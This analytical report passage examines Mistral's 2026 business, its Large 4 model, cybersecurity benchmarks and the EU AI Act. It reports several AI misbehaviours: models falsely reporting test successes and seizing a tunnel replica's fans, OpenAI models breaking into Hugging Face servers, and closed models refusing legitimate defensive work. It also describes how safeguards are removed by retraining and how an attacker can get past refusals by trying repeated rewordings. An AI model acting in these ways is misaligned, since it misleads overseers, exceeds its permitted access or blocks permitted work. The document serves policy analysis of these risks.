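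Customers' exposure to American law depends partly on who runs the software. Dastin describes Mistral's French sites as an alternative to US-controlled infrastructure for Microsoft's cloud customers, which is true of the buildings and servers. But if Microsoft manages a customer's account and can reach the data, an American warrant can force it to hand the data over, and an export order could make it close the account. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, promised "continuous and assured access", but he cannot guarantee it if American law requires Microsoft to cut access off. The disconnected version protects customers much better because neither company can read the data or switch off a model remotely, though users would still depend on Microsoft for updates.

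In its agreement with Microsoft, Mistral seems to be giving up some of its independence to grow faster. This is good for France if Microsoft rents a minority of the machines and French customers have priority in an emergency. Neither company has published terms that show whether both conditions are met.

### A Chinese model on Mistral's servers

Mistral announced on 11 August that it would host Z.ai's GLM-5.2 alongside its own models. It promised the same regional controls and service commitments for GLM-5.2 as for its own models, and said it would later add other developers' open models. Amazon's cloud division sells a similar choice of models through its Bedrock service, according to TechCentral.ie.

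The main risk for customers is hidden flaws from training, as is usual with Chinese open-weight models. The US government put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on a trade blacklist in January 2025. The listing restricts what suppliers may send to the company but does not stop others from running its published models. Defending the decision, Mensch told the Financial Times that it gave customers a choice while protecting their data with regional controls.

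The decision looks worse for French AI development. In August Mistral had no model of its own that could compete with GLM-5.2, and customers who needed a stronger open model would otherwise have gone elsewhere. But hosting other developers' models is a weaker business than selling unique ones, because Scaleway or any other European cloud company can download and host the same models. Mistral now has a competitive model in Large 4, so GLM-5.2 matters less to its customers.

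The announcement and the 1 GW plan led critics to argue that Mistral was abandoning model development to rent out GPUs. The French Tech Journal dismissed this as more European doom-mongering. The founders' early statements support both sides. Contrary Research quotes Mensch as saying in December 2023 that he aimed to build a European champion with an "open, responsible, and decentralized approach to technology". Hosting open models in Europe fits that aim reasonably well. Two months later he said Mistral existed to be the most capital-efficient AI company in the world, which is hard to reconcile with a $50 billion construction plan.

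Mensch answered the critics in September. "We have built Mistral to train models and to scale them," he told the Financial Times, adding that the new money would give Mistral about as much computing as the Chinese developers have. Mistral gave a better answer seven weeks later by releasing Large 4. Mensch had also described the move into infrastructure well before August, telling deputies that a small company cannot start with basic cloud services, where profit margins are thin, so it should start with AI and use those profits to expand into the rest.

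The two businesses risk competing for the same GPUs. A chip rented to Microsoft or running GLM-5.2 brings in money this month, while a chip training the next Mistral model may bring in nothing for a year. The share of its chips that Mistral reserves for training would be the best measure of whether it has changed its purpose, but Mistral does not publish that figure.

### The French state as a customer

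Mensch estimated that public bodies worldwide provided about 20% of Mistral's software revenue in May, and French ones about 10%. If the French share were the same across all revenue, a year at the $1 billion rate would bring in about €87 million from the French public sector, less than a tenth of the research budget.

The armed forces have the clearest contract. On 16 December 2025, their ministry awarded Mistral a framework agreement that gives the forces, the ministry's departments and affiliated public bodies access to the company's generative AI tools, according to Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*. AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, oversees the agreement. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so it does not show how much the ministry has bought.

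Mistral gives the ministry unusual freedom in using its tools. Mensch said the company explains how reliable they are but claims no say over how the armed forces use them, because it lacks the democratic legitimacy to decide. French generals may find this reassuring after Anthropic's dispute with the US government over military contracts, but it also means the supplier won't act as a check if the ministry makes a bad decision. Mensch also argued that France could not let an American model such as Anthropic's Mythos scan the army's code. This is a strong argument for using a domestic supplier, even one with a weaker model.

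Civilian ministries moved more slowly. Mensch named the state's digital directorate and the employment agency France Travail among Mistral's customers, but in May he said the company had nothing in French central government on the scale of its work in Luxembourg. Luxembourg's administration was using Mistral under a national partnership, and in September the country became a shareholder.

On 16 June, the French government tried to catch up. It barred civil servants from tools such as ChatGPT to protect sensitive data, required them to use a French model, and began extending several AI tools to all staff, according to Imperatrice (2026) in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*. At a hypothetical price of €5 a month each, licences for the state's roughly 2.5 million employees would cost €150 million a year, more than the estimate above of Mistral's current revenue from the French public sector.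 A ban guarantees the French supplier some users, but it also makes user numbers a poor measure of whether civil servants find the tools useful.

Mensch wants governments to support AI by buying it, and to concentrate their orders on the companies with the most valuable technology instead of spreading subsidies. He has an obvious interest in this, but orders have an advantage over grants because the state gets a working service and can stop paying if it is poor. A ministry restricted to French models, however, has very few suppliers to choose from. It could protect itself by requiring that another French operator be able to run the same model, but under Large 4's licence this would need Mistral's agreement.

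### What French companies have bought

Most evidence about AI use in large companies comes from Mistral or from customers quoted in its announcements. Mistral says it works with more than 125 large companies, including Airbus and HSBC, and Mensch told deputies that BNP Paribas, Stellantis and TotalEnergies were customers. He also claimed fivefold productivity gains in some customer service departments. Cyrielle Chatelain, the deputy leading the inquiry's report, said its members had asked several times for economy-wide studies of AI's productivity gains and received no answer. Mensch replied that such studies were still rare because agents had become able to work through a whole day only about six months earlier.

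The amounts customers commit to spend are more informative than a list of their names. CMA CGM announced in April 2025 that it would spend €100 million with Mistral over five years. That averages €20 million a year, or about 2% of Mistral's revenue target, so a few dozen customers of that size would be enough to reach it. CMA CGM's chief executive, Rodolphe Saadé, said in Mistral's August announcement that deployment was under way among thousands of employees. Samsung has confirmed that it plans to use Mistral in chipmaking, but both companies are also investors in Mistral.

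The national statistics office, INSEE, provides a baseline for French business that is independent of AI companies. Its 2024 survey found that 10% of companies with at least ten employees used some form of AI, as did about a third of those with 250 or more. The survey counts every kind of AI from any supplier, and use has certainly risen since. Even so, the figures suggest that most smaller companies had only recently started using any AI when French politicians began to worry about losing American AI.

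Some customers who want control choose a supplier other than Mistral. In July, Airbus turned to the French cloud company Scaleway, O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand reported in *La Machine #86* the same week as the Microsoft deal. French AI could therefore have several suppliers, with Mistral strongest in models and others competing to run them.

Ecosia, a Berlin search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, left Mistral for Chinese models in October. Atlantico's *Mistral, Ecosia et la souveraineté numérique européenne, une fracture franco-allemande exposée* (2026) presents this as choosing performance over a local supplier. Ecosia left before Mistral published Large 4's weights, so it may have judged the company on older models. But Mistral should find it easy to keep a customer like Ecosia, a European company with a public mission and good reason to prefer a European supplier. If Large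 4 does not win back such customers, Mistral will have to rely more on banks, armies and ministries, which have stronger reasons to pay for control.

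## Safety and regulation of French open-weight models

Once a bank or a ministry has downloaded Mistral Large 4, neither a foreign government nor Mistral can take the model away. The same is true when a criminal downloads it. A country that wants this protection against the US government therefore has to accept that some people will misuse the model and that nobody can stop them by switching it off.

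### What Mistral can no longer do

The developer of a hosted model can read suspicious requests, close accounts and tighten the filters around the model. After the American order in June, Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5, and every user got it when access returned. If researchers found a similar weakness in Large 4, Mistral could protect the customers on its own servers and publish a corrected version, but anyone who preferred the old version could keep using it.

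Anyone with a copy of a model can also train it further, and researchers have repeatedly shown that a modest amount of extra training can remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Mistral could sue a company that broke its licence, but the threat of a lawsuit would do little to deter a criminal group.

### How good Large 4 is at cybersecurity

These limits matter most in cybersecurity, which Mistral promotes as one of Large 4's main selling points. European demand was strong well before the release. In May 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to selected technology firms, banks and security companies, and European institutions largely lacked access, according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026). Mistral was soon testing a cybersecurity model with BNP Paribas. The bank's IT chief, Marc Camus, said that the speed and scale at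 which flaws were being found had changed the task, as heise online's *European answer to Mythos* reports.

Large 4 scores 51% on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, which tests whether a model can find, confirm and repair security flaws in software without breaking anything. On Mistral's own chart, two Chinese open models score higher, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 57% and MiMo-V2.6-Pro with 56%, and a third, GLM-5.3 Flash, is one point behind Large 4. Mistral's Pierre Stock, however, told Nolan that Large 4 was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. It leads the open models from outside China by a wide margin.

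Mistral also reported that the preview scored 82%, the highest of any model, on the part of the index that requires a model to reproduce a known flaw and then repair it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task, so the ranking partly measures willingness. That willingness is useful to a defender who needs the work done, but the ranking does not show that Large 4 is more skilled than the American models. The refusals probably also make Large 4's place among the top five models on the whole index look better than it is.

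The independent evidence is fairly good so far. Artificial Analysis's revised tests support Mistral's statements about cybersecurity but also show weaknesses in programming, according to LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026). The security company Orange Cyberdefense plans to test the model in depth. The American consulting firm Booz Allen, which Mistral quotes in its announcement, found that Large 4 matched other leading models on recall, the share of real flaws that a model detects. Recall takes no account of false alarms, so even a program that marked every line of code as dangerous would have perfect recall.

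### The case for a model that refuses less

Mistral argues that fixing software often starts with proving that a flaw is real, and that safety filters in closed models block this work. It adds that losing access to a model during an attack is itself a security risk.

The best example of safeguards hindering defenders in a real incident comes from Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI models broke into its servers during a test. Nolan reports that Hugging Face's staff tried to defend their systems with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work, and then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

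One answer to Mistral's argument is that developers can give trusted defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos. This is a good answer for defenders who can count on access, but French hospitals and banks cannot. Few Europeans had access to Mythos in May, and those who did lost it in June. Mistral's argument is therefore considerably stronger in France than in the United States.

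But Mistral also wants Large 4 to refuse attackers. In Mistral's own tests, the released model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests from three public test sets, compared with 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3 and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Developers can train their models to recognise prompts from public test sets, and openly malicious prompts are the easiest to refuse. A defender and an attacker may both ask the model to confirm the same flaw, in much the same words, and the model usually cannot check who is asking.

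A 96.6% refusal rate still leaves about one request in 29 unrefused. If each new wording had an independent 3.4% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 wordings would succeed about half the time. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent. A hosted provider could notice the repeated refusals and close the account. When the model runs on the attacker's own machine, no provider is monitoring the attempts, and the attacker can also train the model to stop refusing.

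Mistral's record gives outsiders some reason to want their own measurements. In May 2025, testers found that its Pixtral-Large model was 60 times more likely to produce child sexual exploitation material than two leading American models, according to Euronews' *Mistral AI models 60 times more prone to generate child sexual exploitation* (2025). Mistral said it would examine the results in detail. The finding is weak evidence about Large 4, because Pixtral-Large is an old model and the danger is a different one, but it shows that Mistral released a model with far weaker safeguards than its competitors'.

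### Three weeks of testing

Mistral said in its preview announcement that security companies, vetted partners and "state authorities" would test a version of the model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities before the weights came out. Mistral evidently thought that only people it had checked should get this version. After the release, the company said testing with governments and corporate users had improved the model's performance, according to Reuters' *Mistral AI Publicly Releases Large 4, Targets Cybersecurity Users* (2026).

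Mistral has published benchmark scores, the refusal rate and favourable comments from security companies. It does not appear to have named the state authorities or published their findings. It would be especially useful to know whether any tester tried to remove the safeguards by retraining the model, and whether an authority could have delayed the release. LeMagIT also found that publishing the weights revealed little about the model's strengths and flaws.

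The schedule raises two further doubts. Before the testing was over, Mistral promised to release the weights by the end of October, which left little room for an unwelcome result. It also kept training the model during the testing, so unless the testers received updated versions, they tested a model noticeably weaker at terminal work than the one released. This would be a minor problem for a hosted model, because the developer can keep testing after the launch and withdraw the model.

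### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

French specialists are cautious in judging how AI will affect cybersecurity. Vincent Strubel, the head of the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, said in October that AI was a "force multiplier" but would not make impossible attacks possible, according to Le Fil IA's *Comment les agents IA bouleversent la cybersécurité, défensive et offensive* (2026), an AI-written summary of a press report. The French AI and Digital Council considers it too early to say whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. Its note *AI & cybersecurity*, written after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, advises organisations to install updates regularly, control access strictly and not wait for the most advanced models.

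On 7 December, ANSSI and two other public bodies published their own tests of AI models on tasks involving the Linux operating system and a replica of a road tunnel. According to Boero (2026), in *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux*, models took control of the replica's fans but also reported successes they had not achieved. Such false reports probably hurt defenders more than attackers, because a hospital wrongly told that a flaw is repaired may stay exposed for months, whereas an attacker wrongly told that a break-in worked loses only a little time.

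The strongest argument for Mistral's decision is that Large 4 gave attackers little that was new. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024 judging open models by their marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what already exists. When Large 4 came out, attackers could already download two Chinese models with higher cybersecurity scores, and at least one other Chinese model refused far fewer malicious requests.

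As long as stronger open models are already available, the benefit of Large 4 is larger than the added risk. Criminals do not care where a model was trained, so they can use the Chinese models instead. Defenders could download those models too, which reduces the benefit of Large 4, but many will not, because organisations such as armies and power companies have good reason to keep Chinese models away from their code.

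Mistral wants to build the world's most capable models and release them openly. If it succeeds, it will at some point have a model that is clearly better at cyberattacks than any model attackers can already download, and the argument from marginal risk will count against releasing it. Mistral could then give defenders several months of private access to fix the flaws the model finds before it releases the weights, since most large organisations cannot fix much in three weeks.

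French organisations are under little legal pressure to be faster. In mid-October, almost two years after the EU deadline, the bill that would apply the EU's newer cybersecurity rules in France was still waiting for a debate in the full Assemblée nationale (Loupia, 2026, *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*).

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, including open ones. The European Commission classifies them by the amount of computation used to train them. According to CSET, the Georgetown research centre, a model trained with more than 10²³ operations generally counts as general-purpose, and one trained with more than 10²⁵ is presumed to pose a systemic risk. The developer can try to rebut that presumption, and the Commission may change the higher threshold.

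| Type of model | Main duties of the developer |
|---|---|
| General-purpose | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
| General-purpose, under a free and open-source licence | Copyright policy and summary of the training data |
| Presumed systemic risk, open or closed | All the duties of a general-purpose model, plus testing for dangerous abilities, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft or tampering |

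The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already included the exemption for open-source models, but not for those that pose a systemic risk. Large 4 probably would not qualify for the lighter rules anyway. Mistral protects its income by requiring a separate commercial licence for certain uses, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines do not accept a licence with that requirement as free and open source.

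Large 4 appears to cross the higher threshold. Its training used an estimated 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and only the bottom of that range would not exceed the threshold. The Commission also counts later training, so the three weeks of reinforcement learning in October added to the total. Mistral has not published the exact number.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold. Companies normally plan the size of a training run in advance, so Mistral's notification was probably due before the preview. No notification for Large 4 appears to be public, but this is weak evidence of a breach because developers do not have to announce their notifications. The act also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which should eventually settle the matter.

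Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta declined, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories with systemic-risk models commit to a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", which explains how they assess dangers and decide whether a model is safe enough to release (METR, 2025). Mistral does not seem to have published one for Large 4. A signatory may give the full text only to the Commission, but a published summary would answer many of the questions about the October tests.

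The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is demanding for an open model because it requires safeguards that can withstand attempts to bypass them or train them away, taking into account how the developer distributes the model. No known method makes refusals in published weights fully resistant to retraining. Mistral's best defence is probably to show that Large 4 would not be dangerous enough to matter even without its refusals. The comparison with the Chinese models would help, but a fair test would have to use a copy with the safeguards removed.

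### Enforcement after publication

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to MLex's *AI model providers see final draft of EU AI Act's code* (2025). Under the act's timetable, the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, but this grace period does not cover Large 4, which came out in October 2026.

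The Commission can now demand documents, test models itself, order developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mistral's 2025 revenue was almost certainly below €500 million, which would cap its fine at €15 million, about 0.5% of the money it raised in September.

The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is very strong against a closed model. The Commission could make Mistral remove Large 4 from Hugging Face and stop serving it to customers, but neither the Commission nor Washington could recover the copies already downloaded. European regulation of open models therefore has to work mostly before publication, and the Commission should pay more attention to the weeks between a preview and a release than to the size of later fines.

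### INESIA

France has had its own AI security institute, INESIA, since early 2025. It brings together staff from ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer it jointly, according to ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*.

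INESIA studies cyberattacks, AI agents, sensitive knowledge in biology and chemistry, and the manipulation of public debate. It presented its work at a conference in Paris on 7 December and announced its plans for 2027, which include developing French expertise in adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a model fail) and closer technical cooperation with similar institutes abroad. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) reports that Inria has separately started a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating AI, equivalent to about 2% of the €655 million the government announced for AI in June.

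The institute helps apply the AI Act, but the Commission enforces it against developers of general-purpose models. The institute has no power of its own to stop a release. Unnamed state authorities took part in Mistral's October tests. ANSSI or INESIA would have been natural choices, but neither has been publicly confirmed as a participant.

INESIA could still be very useful. It has access to people who know how to test attacks safely, and it could examine a copy of the next Mistral model with the safeguards removed before the model's public release. But the French state is also Mistral's customer, shareholder and political supporter, and the enterprise directorate, which helps to steer INESIA, also promotes French AI suppliers. If INESIA published its main findings on each large French model, outsiders would have less reason to worry about this conflict of interest.

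### Safety without a slowdown

The French government has taken more interest in AI risks this autumn. Emmanuel Macron devoted a defence council to AI on 14 October, the day after Jensen Huang's announcements in Paris. On 9 November he invited European researchers and companies to the Élysée for a meeting on AI safety, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) reports that France is far behind the United States and China in building models and is trying to gain influence through its expertise in safety. The government does not appear to have called for slower AI development.

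France has usually argued for lighter AI regulation. In late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding obligations for the large models covered by the AI Act, and preferred codes of conduct. At the Franco-German summit in November 2025, the two governments asked for a 12-month delay to the act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that helps select job applicants. That delay would not change the duties for Large 4. In July 2025, Arthur Mensch and other European executives had asked for a two-year pause in the act's main obligations, but Mistral signed the code of practice that month.

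In Paris, Huang rejected calls to slow AI down and said that developers could build it safely, Hürriyet Daily News reports. He was responding to fears that AI could escape human control and to concerns about data centres' electricity use. Nvidia would lose a great deal from a slowdown, since developers buy its chips mainly to train and run larger models. But he has a reasonable point about Europe. If Europe alone slowed down, the leading American and Chinese models would keep improving and France would depend on them even more.

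Supporters of a slowdown do not seem to have answered Huang's Paris remarks directly, but they had already disputed his assumption that safety can keep up with development. They want evidence of safety before development goes any further. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio helped draft the safety chapter of the EU's code, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). In 2023 he signed an open letter that asked all developers to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. In October 2025 he also signed a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would surpass humans at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

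They also want limits that apply to everyone, which answers Huang's objection about Europe falling behind. In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety, a Paris organisation, helped launch a call for governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Governments do not appear to have reached such an agreement. The practical dispute is therefore whether the United States and China would accept common limits and let others check compliance. Huang's position is easier to defend if those two countries would never do so.

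France's interests differ from Nvidia's on limits to AI training. If governments agreed to halt training runs above 10²⁷ operations, Mistral could keep scaling up for years, since it used about a hundredth of that for Large 4, while its American competitors would have to stop or slow down. This would narrow the gap that Huang told Europeans to close, but it would also reduce demand for his chips. France would also need to accept limits on publishing model weights, because no treaty could recall weights already released if others later judged the model too dangerous.
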